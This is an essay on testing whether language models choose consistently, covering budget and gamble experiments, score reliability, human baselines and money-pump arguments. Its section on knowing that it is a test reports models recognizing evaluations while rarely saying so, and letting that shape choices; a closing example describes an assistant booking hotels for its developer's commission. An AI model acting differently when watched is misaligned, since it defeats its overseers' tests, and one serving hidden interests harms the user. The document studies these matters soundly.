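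The two STEER batteries also differ in how much a question's subject affected performance. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's ability to pick the option with the highest expected utility varied a lot by subject and was worst for medical treatments, where it became less reliable but not more cautious. In *STEER-ME*, most models performed about equally well across subjects. Changing the story around a calculation may matter less than it used to, but both batteries still use exam questions. The failures in the shopping experiments came from page position and sales messages, which a plain choice between two gambles doesn't include.

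Correlating scores across models could help us find out, but it needs many models. With only seven, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero on a standard test. Zhou and colleagues also found that models that do well in one domain tend to do well in most others, and that larger models do better overall. A correlation between scores on gambles and shopping might therefore reflect general ability, which the tester would need to account for.

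Predicting particular choices by a single model would be more informative. Suppose a model would pay at most $35 to avoid a 10% risk of losing $300. The tester then has it book a $300 flight for a customer who has a 10% chance of having to cancel, and the website offers insurance that refunds the fare. If the model's answers about gambles carry over, it should buy the insurance at $25 and refuse it at $45. If it buys at $45 whenever the website marks the insurance as "recommended", its answers about gambles didn't predict how it would spend the customer's money.

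## What carries over from experiments on people

Economists designed most of these tests for people. As precautions, they pay participants, recruit many of them, keep sessions short and try not to reveal what they are looking for. Some of these precautions are unnecessary with a language model, and others need to be adapted.

### Paying for one choice

In a typical budget experiment, a participant makes 25 or 50 choices, and the experimenter then draws one at random and pays her for it. She should therefore treat each choice as though it were the only one. If she were paid for every choice, she could take a risk on one because she had already won plenty on another.

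This reasoning assumes that she obeys the independence axiom. With 50 rounds, each choice gives her a 1/50 chance of getting what she picked, mixed with the outcomes of the other rounds. If mixing can change how she ranks two gambles, she may choose differently in the experiment than she would if offered only one choice. The payment method may therefore distort some of the human data on independence. A tester can avoid this problem with a model by asking each question in a new conversation that doesn't mention other rounds.

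A model has no use for money, so researchers either describe an imaginary payment or don't mention one. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on models and found that four described payments, six didn't and two described them for some tasks. In their own budget experiments, removing the payment rule didn't substantially change the consistency of any of the four models. Raising the stakes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score.

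Stakes have a clearer effect on attitudes to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had nine models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller number. The tokens were worth nothing at first, but later prompts linked them to extra computing hardware for an AI, to stronger steering of its behaviour, or to money for a person at $10 a token. Every model except GPT-5.6 responded to at least one of these claims, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards the sure amount. When tokens meant money for a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 0.67 fewer sure tokens in place of a gamble worth ten on average.

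Claude Sonnet 5 also grew more cautious as the sums rose. It would accept about $9 for certain in place of a gamble worth $10 on average, and about $7.6 million in place of one worth $10 million. Three other leading models showed the same pattern, as people do with real money, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B accepted amounts close to the average payoff throughout.

None of this is inconsistent in itself. Caution that grows with the stakes can fit a utility function, and a token that buys hardware is a different good from a worthless token. But a firm that tests a model on small sums can't assume the model will treat large sums the same way.

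Changing only the units of the payoffs should not change an agent's choices. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), rescaling the payoffs had no consequence for anyone, but it changed Grok's cooperation by up to 0.636, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. People's choices usually change only modestly, even when the amount of real money at stake changes a lot.

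A model might also respond to an offer of pay because it is imitating a paid participant. *Artificial Effort* (2026) can detect this because it independently varies whether a prompt offers money and whether it gives the model a human persona. If the offer changes the model's behavior only when the model has a human persona, imitation is the likely explanation.

### Who counts as a subject

When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o money to share with another player, it gave away half the money, $50, in all 100 runs. If 100 people had done this, we would conclude that nearly everyone splits the money equally. The 100 runs show only that GPT-4o does so with that prompt. Buchanan and Foster note that answers to the same prompt differ only through random sampling. More runs therefore give a more precise estimate of each answer's probability, but they don't add subjects.

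Suppose a researcher asks one model the same question 1,000 times, and it takes a sure amount over a gamble 700 times. She reports that language models take the sure amount 70% of the time, give or take 3 points. She then tests four more models, also 1,000 times each, and they take it 20%, 95%, 40% and 85% of the time. The average is now 62%. If she counts 5,000 independent subjects, her margin of error is just over one point. If she counts five, it is 39 points. The correct calculation for a claim about models in general is

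variance of the average = (variance between models ÷ number of models) + (variance of one answer ÷ total number of answers)

Extra samples shrink only the second term. Even five may be too high a count, because models from the same company often share training data and methods.

Whether to sample more models or more prompts depends on the question. A company choosing a model to book its freight needs to test that model on many different bookings and wordings, while a claim about language models in general needs many models. Giving one model 400 invented personas still amounts to 400 prompts to one model. The personas can stand in for 400 human subjects only if they differ from one another as real people do. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's answers can shift in the same direction whether it is told it is male or female.

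Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5's preferences varied much less than people's. They compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different people, so we would expect this result whatever the model's preferences were.

The opposite mistake is to treat many people as one chooser. Ge and colleagues pooled their 360 participants and found them less decisive than the models, but pooled choices would also look undecided if half the participants always picked A and the other half always picked B.

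### Fatigue and memory

People get tired during long experiments. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, had 148 people repeatedly divide hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend. Ten reported being very much fatigued halfway through, and 29 at the end. Choices still became slightly more consistent, with the average CCEI rising by about 0.04, probably because of practice.

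A model that starts each question in a new conversation doesn't get tired or learn from earlier rounds, so a tester can ask it thousands of questions. But the test is also harder for the model than it was for people, because the model can't stay consistent by copying its earlier answers.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the earlier rounds visible, which makes the comparison fairer because it is closer to what people experience. A test of the model itself still needs new conversations, though. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, the tester should also run it with those notes.

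### Does a score repeat?

If the CCEI measures a lasting trait, people who score high today should also score high next month. Nitsch and colleagues tested this in their own experiments and in five published datasets. Their measure of reliability is, in simplified form,

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within a person)

By the standard they used, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and good reliability starts at 0.75.

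| What they compared | Reliability of the CCEI |
|---|---|
| Same task twice in one session, 53 people, 20 rounds each time | 0.28–0.63 |
| Same task twice in one session, 148 people, 40 rounds each time | 0.43–0.52 |
| Three ways of presenting the same kind of budget | 0.07–0.41 |
| Same task five months apart, 97 people | 0.51 |
| Five published datasets | 0.18–0.50 |

Most of the published datasets contained only one session, so Nitsch and colleagues compared one half of each person's choices with the other half. Scores based on all the choices are probably somewhat more reliable. Even so, the population average predicted a person's second score about twice as well as her first score did.

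Careless mistakes don't seem to be the main reason the scores are unreliable, since letting people revise some of their choices didn't make the scores more reliable. Nitsch and colleagues think the reason is that most people score close to the top, so they differ little from one another. If scores typically differ by 0.05 between people and by 0.05 between one person's attempts, reliability is 0.5. If people differed by 0.15 instead, with the same variation between attempts, reliability would be 0.9.

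This doesn't refute the link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch study, because noise of this kind normally weakens a correlation. But a single score is a poor basis for judging an individual. At a more basic level, people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025).

Mikaelson and colleagues ran similar checks on models. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount that the model treated as equal in value to the gamble. The table shows how much this amount varied, in tokens. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others give the largest difference between versions of the question.

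| Model | Repeated runs | Rewording | Irrelevant added sentence | Order of options | Sure amounts together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper describes Opus 5 as much more stable than the others, but its spread is larger, which means it is less stable. The columns for rewording and added sentences also leave out the most variable fifth of the versions, so a few bad wordings could have large effects that don't appear in the table.

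Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models give stable answers because they calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on the wording. Older models moved closer to the average payoff when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. Models can also give stable answers without calculating averages. When a low outcome would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, they were cautious and hardly changed their answers when the wording changed. They were less stable when a low outcome only meant less revenue or fewer trips. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that answers stay stable when one rule clearly applies.

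Consistent answers on one gamble also don't guarantee the same attitude to risk on others. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers barely varied in the table, but as the sums rose from $10 to $10 million, it went from valuing gambles at their average payoff to valuing them about 8% below it.

Translation can matter more than rewording. In *Cash or Comfort* (2025), which asked how much money models would accept for inconveniences such as lost time, changing the prompt's language had by far the largest effect. French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher amounts than English ones, and the cost of living doesn't seem to explain the difference.

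Developers also replace models, so a retest after five months may involve a different model under the same product name. GPT-4.1 valued the token gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.29. A tester should record the exact version and repeat the test after every update.

The reliability ratio can be low for models, as for people, simply because they all score about the same, so testers should also report the spread in the original units. The ratio is necessary for ranking models, but someone using one model mainly needs to know how much its choices vary.

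### Questions already in the training data

Kahneman and Tversky's gambles appear in many textbooks, usually alongside people's typical answers and an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent. A model could therefore look human by recalling the answers, or rational by recalling the explanation. Some students have also read about these experiments, but a researcher can recruit people who haven't.

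Comparisons of famous problems with altered versions give mixed results. In 2023, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 handled many classic problems well, but that small changes could make its answers much worse. Zhou and colleagues made light changes to three famous tests and found little difference in most scores. Ge and colleagues used gambles that resemble classic ones without copying them. This reduces the risk that models repeat memorized answers, but without testing the originals too, the study can't show how much memorization affects the results.

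Changing the story as well as the numbers disguises a famous question better. A tester can also alter the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In Kahneman and Tversky's second question, for example, the tester could lower the chance of winning 3,000 from 25% to 20%, the same as the chance of winning 4,000. A model that repeats the textbook lesson, that anyone who took the certain 3,000 in the first question should choose 3,000 again, would then pick the smaller prize at the same odds.

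This problem affects budget tests less, because a program can generate new prices for every round. A model may still have learned a general habit, such as splitting everything evenly, but it can't have memorized the answers.

### Knowing that it is a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That was an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The result doesn't show how often models recognize a test of budgets or gambles, or whether they would choose differently if they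 did.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Some researchers look inside the model instead. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. The paper objects that Anthropic didn't report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

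People in choice experiments know they are in an experiment, and the results can still be useful. Experimenters worry more that participants will guess what the study is about and try to give the expected answer. A model might do something similar by calculating average payoffs whenever a question looks like an economics exercise. Its answers would then be consistent, even across separate conversations, but it might not use the same formula when booking a hotel.

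The tester can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices by presenting the same options in two ways, once as a bare question and once as part of an ordinary job, such as choosing a supplier from a long email thread. If the choices match, awareness probably matters little for that test. If they differ, the cause could be either awareness or the extra detail in the job. Telling the model in half of the bare questions that it is taking a test would help separate the two.

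### Models trained on human choices

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers might want to replace the participants with a model trained to choose as people do. The best-known example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025). Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, it was better than existing psychological models at predicting the choices of people whose data it hadn't been trained on.

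Critics doubt that Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, is a realistic participant just because it predicts people's choices well. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues report that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur often still predicted people's original choices well. It may therefore rely more on patterns in participants' earlier answers than on the instructions.

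People often repeat themselves, so their earlier answers are a strong clue to their next one. Predicting someone's next choice from her real previous choices is also easier than generating a whole session without them. Namazova and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur the harder task in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

Whole sessions matter most for testing consistency. Suppose half of all people rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. People then split 50–50 on every pair, and nobody's choices form a cycle. A model that matched those percentages but drew each answer separately would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Centaur could avoid this mistake because it can take earlier answers into account, but accuracy on single choices doesn't show that it does. Until someone shows that its complete sessions have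 the same consistency scores as people's, it can help researchers design experiments but can't supply the human baseline.

### A fair human baseline

People and models should face the same items, in equal numbers and in the same format. Chen and colleagues did this well by randomly assigning people to the same three versions of the budget task that GPT-3.5 took. People and models should also have the same payment rule, practice questions and access to earlier answers, even if only the people receive money.

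The rules for excluding answers also need to be the same for people and models. Nitsch and colleagues dropped the 8% of measurements in which participants failed an attention check. Wang and colleagues replaced a model's invalid answers until they had 25 valid ones per run, and recorded how often they did so. Removing bad answers from only one group makes that group look better, so a tester should publish the results with and without exclusions.

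The tester should calculate a separate score for each person. An average CCEI of 0.95 could mean that everyone scored 0.95, or that nine people in ten scored 1 and the tenth scored 0.5. A model with a score of 0.95 would be typical in the first group and less consistent than 90% of people in the second.

A model can match the distribution of human scores without choosing as people do, however. Wang and colleagues drew one score from a model and one from the human sample, and judged which was more likely to be human. All four models passed this test, including GPT-4o, which averaged 1.000 on the risk task. A model that always scores 1 can pass because many people also score 1, and people with perfect scores can have very different preferences.

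Some of the spread in human scores is also noise. To find out how much people really differ, the tester has to measure each person at least twice, just as she repeats the questions for a model.

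## Which standard should count as passing

Even with reliable scores for people and models, a tester has to decide which scores are good, because the same answers can pass by one standard and fail by another. One view is that a model should obey the axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends them in *Money-Pump Arguments* as requirements of rationality, and Andrews proposes using them to test and train models. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents instead want the models to resemble people. Buchanan and Foster ask whose preferences a model imposes when it acts for someone, which suggests a third standard, fidelity to that person's preferences.

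### Paying for what you already have

The main argument for the axioms is that breaking them can cost money. Gustafsson's money pump, in which the chooser knows every offer in advance, works against cyclic preferences like the freight model's and also against the common-ratio switch. Someone who makes that switch prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

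Suppose she holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning a prize, and the prize is an 80% chance of 4,000. Overall, the ticket gives her a 20% chance of 4,000. If she wins the prize, she may swap it for 3,000 in cash. Before the draw, a broker offers to remove the option to swap for a small fee. She knows she would take the cash if she won, so refusing the broker would effectively leave her with a 25% chance of 3,000. She prefers the original ticket, even after the fee, so she pays. She could have kept that ticket for free by refusing both the broker's offer and the swap.

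The argument assumes that she is willing to pay at least a little for whatever she strictly prefers, that she predicts her own later choices, and that each choice depends only on the options still open to her. Gustafsson calls this last assumption decision-tree separability, and many objections target it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, for example, objects that a chooser could look at the whole sequence of offers before she starts. If she then stuck to the best plan, she would keep the ticket.

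Gustafsson replies that sticking to the plan means the agent must refuse the cash when she prefers to take it. She could change her preferences so that she no longer prefers the cash, but then she has given up the preferences the argument is directed against.

This reply seems weaker when the chooser is software. A developer can make a program carry out its plan, and the person whose money is at stake needn't care whether each step is rational on its own. But a language model that handles each offer in a new conversation has no access to its earlier plan, so it must be given a record of its earlier choices.

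### An incomplete preference that costs nothing

Exploitation arguments are least convincing for completeness. The shopper who couldn't rank the apple and the orange, even after a small price cut, has what *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) calls a preferential gap.

Suppose a model manages a museum's collection and has a preferential gap between a Roman vase in the collection and a medieval map, meaning that it prefers neither, even if a few hundred dollars is added to one of them. A dealer offers the map in exchange for the vase, then offers to sell the vase back for the map plus $100. The model might accept both offers, since neither goes against its preferences. The museum would then have the same vase and $100 less.

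Thornley's solution is a rule that the model must never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the model takes the map, it turns down the vase. Accepting the second offer would leave the museum with the vase but $100 less, which is worse than the vase alone, so the model refuses and the museum keeps the map. The model has lost nothing and never acted against a preference.

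The rule can't force the model to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance. Suppose the model has given up the vase, two options remain, and the rule forbids the better one because it is worse than the vase. The other option is worse still, so by transitivity it is also worse than the vase. The model would have foreseen this and kept the vase.

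Gustafsson has a harder test for choosers with gaps. The dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when the model accepts one:

1. Pay $100 and keep the vase.
2. Pay $200 and keep the vase.
3. Exchange the vase for the map.
4. Exchange the vase for the map and pay $100.

A model that ignores its past refusals might pay for the map at the fourth offer, so it would take the map for free at the third. At the second offer, it might pay $200 for the vase, because it has no preference between doing that and refusing, which would lead to the free map. To avoid the risk of paying $200, it pays $100 for the vase at the first offer, although it could have refused all four offers and paid nothing. Thornley's rule prevents this loss because a model that has refused the vase at $100 won't later pay $200 for it, and a model that has refused the free map won't later pay for the map.

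Gustafsson accepts that requiring choosers to stick to their plans in this way would block his argument, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan at the fourth offer, when the free map is no longer available. He and Thornley are partly asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether capable AI systems will end up with complete preferences. For Thornley's purpose, it is enough that a system could follow the rule.

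### What the theorems leave out

Thornley's larger point is that, contrary to a common claim in AI safety, the theorems people cite don't prove that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another one available to it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | Any link to losses |
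| Savage's theorem | A similar result, with probabilities derived from preferences | Any link to losses |
| Dutch book argument | Incoherent probabilities expose an agent to a sure loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility under some probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

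Other researchers disagree about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell discuss an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Wentworth once considered this harmless but now argues that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Petersen (2023) presents theorems to the contrary in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that his proposal only makes the agent settle its preferences at the start.

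The museum example gives this objection some support. Once the model has given up the vase, it acts as if it prefers the map to the vase minus $100, though it had no such preference before. Someone who saw only that sequence of choices could explain it with an ordinary utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) also states a theorem for a fully predictable world in which values depend on the final state. Thornley seems right about the classic theorems, but that doesn't rule out narrower results like this one.

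Preferential gaps may even be useful. Thornley has proposed building AI systems with them so that the systems don't resist being shut down. An agent with no preference about whether someone presses its off switch has little reason to spend resources preventing it.

To look for a gap with forced choices, the tester can add $100 to one option and ask again in new conversations. If the model still picks each option about half the time, a gap is a plausible explanation. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that without completeness, some sensitivity to wording can be rational. A model with a gap between the vase and the map might reasonably lean towards the vase when the description emphasizes its age. That wouldn't justify a shopping model paying more for headphones because a seller rewords the same return rate.

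### Unknown odds

People also disagree about whether choosers should always obey the independence axiom. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes up than if a black one does. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single probability of black fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that the chance of black is below 1/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, and the chance of "red or yellow" is 1 minus the chance of black. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" therefore implies that the chance of black is above 1/3.

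In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model that explains both choices. In the model, a person considers a range of probabilities and values each gamble by its worst case in that range. If the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The person therefore chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

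This caution may be sensible. The person who filled the urn might also be taking the bets. A purchasing model with no data on a new supplier might reasonably stay with one with a known failure rate. Andrews notes that some people might want such caution in a system facing real uncertainty.

Gustafsson argues that ambiguity aversion can still cost money. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person has a ticket that bets on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. After the toss, she would pay $2 to switch to "black or yellow" if the coin landed heads, or to red if it landed tails. But before the toss, the ticket has exactly a 50% chance of winning with or without the switches, whatever the urn contains, because its two bets together cover each colour once. She knows the switch would cost her $2 and gain her nothing, so she would pay $1 in advance to prevent it. She ends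 up with her original ticket and $1 less, though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer. As before, she could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 154 people divided 50 budgets between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Another 168 people did the same task knowing that each account had a 1/3 chance. The two groups' choices were about equally consistent.

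The researchers also extended the CCEI to measure how closely the choices fit stricter theories. With unknown odds, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal odds, and 68.2% did so for a broad class of theories that allow several possible odds. The broader theories can never fit worse, so some of that gain comes from their flexibility. One theory within the class values a set of holdings as

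1/3 × u(known account) + 2/3 × [α × u(smaller unknown account) + (1 − α) × u(larger unknown account)]

where each account stands for the amount it would pay. At α = 1/2 this is ordinary expected utility, and at α = 1 it is the worst-case model with the widest range of odds. The best-fitting values were mostly just above 1/2, which indicates mild caution. This theory fitted 42.9% of people better than one that sets the odds equal without requiring expected utility, while the equal-odds theory fitted 44.8% better.

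A tester who counts any aversion to unknown odds as a mistake would therefore mark down many people whose choices follow a recognizable rule. It would be fairer to report this aversion separately for models too, especially since most of the models Tak and colleagues tested showed more of it than people typically do.

### Would people correct themselves?

If people break an axiom by mistake, they may want an adviser to correct them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students. They first offered participants rules that could choose between gambles for them. Some rules were axioms, and others were deliberately absurd reversals, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 85% of participants accepted a given axiom, and about 10% accepted its reversal.

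The participants then chose between gambles. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows their responses, except for a few mixed ones.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
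|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed axioms | 20% | 35% | 33% |

These results are good evidence that people regard many violations of IIA and transitivity as mistakes. The evidence is much weaker for independence. In an online follow-up with 500 people, 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its reversal. But when people's choices conflicted with the rule they had accepted, 31% changed their choices to fit it, whether the rule was independence or its reversal. Some people may go along with any rule they have picked. Others may leave a conflict unresolved because fixing it takes effort. In the laboratory, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, though the difference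 could be due to chance.

None of the model experiments described so far asked a model which axioms it accepted and then showed it where its choices violated them. The procedure would be easy to adapt, but it would have to include the reversed axioms. Chatbots are trained to be helpful, so a model might change its answer whenever someone points out a conflict. If it revised its choices just as readily to fit these absurd rules, its revisions would be weak evidence of what it prefers. The tester should also repeat the original questions in new conversations to see whether the revisions last.

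### Simulating people and advising them

A model can be a good adviser and a bad simulator. Suppose 45% of a population makes the common-ratio switch, and a tester asks two models to choose for 100 invented people. Model P never makes the switch, and model Q makes it for 45 of them. Q matches the population's rate exactly, and P is off by 45 percentage points. But if the 100 people are clients who want consistent advice, P's advice is consistent for all of them, while Q's is inconsistent for 45.

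Resemblance to human choices is the right standard for a company that uses a model to predict how customers will respond to a new insurance policy. It is a poor standard for an adviser, because people's first answers include choices that many of them would take back. Even a simulator has to do more than match the total number of people who switch. It should switch when simulating the kinds of people who really do.

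### Choosing for one person

A model that acts for someone also needs to know what that person wants. In Buchanan and Foster's sample question, one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has 12% and 20%. The right choice depends on the client's aversion to risk, measured by β. Under Buchanan and Foster's utility function, the two portfolios are equally good when β is about 0.017, so a client with a β of 0.01 should get the riskier one and a client with a β of 0.03 should get the safer one.

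The tested models differ in how strongly they avoid risk, so a client's portfolio could depend on which company's model she used. If many investors delegate to the same model, its degree of risk aversion could also affect how a whole market allocates money.

Buchanan and Foster show that developers can change this attitude to risk. They gave copies of an open model preset levels of risk aversion by fine-tuning them, which means adjusting their weights through further training. The copies' portfolio choices matched the targets closely, which is good evidence that a client doesn't have to accept a model's default. A firm would still have to check that the new attitude carries over to other wordings and decisions, since a terser question greatly changed the original model's attitude. Andrews reports that Yamin and colleagues have also used diagnostic tasks to study how to steer models towards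 objectives that users specify.

The client's answers may conflict, as they did for many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. A model that copied her choices would repeat her mistakes, but always enforcing the axioms would overrule her when she would rather drop an axiom. If the decision matters, the model could show her the conflict and ask which answer she wants to keep. For routine purchases, it could correct violations of transitivity and IIA by default, since people usually fix those when they see them.

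### Consistency without good aims

Some researchers doubt that rational-choice theory suits language models at all. Andrews cites Tan and colleagues (2025) as an example. A model's answers can change with the role it is given, the wording of the question and the order of the options, so it may not make sense to treat the model as a single chooser.

Consistency tests can provide evidence on this. The results support the critics if no stable utility function fits a model's answers, or if one fits but fails to predict the model's choices in new settings. A function that fits and also predicts those choices is useful whether or not we call it a preference.

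A consistent model can still have bad aims. Suppose a travel assistant always books the hotel that pays its developer the highest commission. Its rankings are transitive, adding another hotel never changes how it ranks the rest, and no one could exploit it as a money pump. Yet it could serve the traveller worse than an erratic assistant, which would sometimes book the right hotel by chance. She would discover the problem only by comparing the bookings with what she asked for.

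Fidelity doesn't guarantee good aims either, because the person giving the instructions may have bad ones. If a smuggler asks for the route with the fewest customs checks, a perfectly faithful model will find it.
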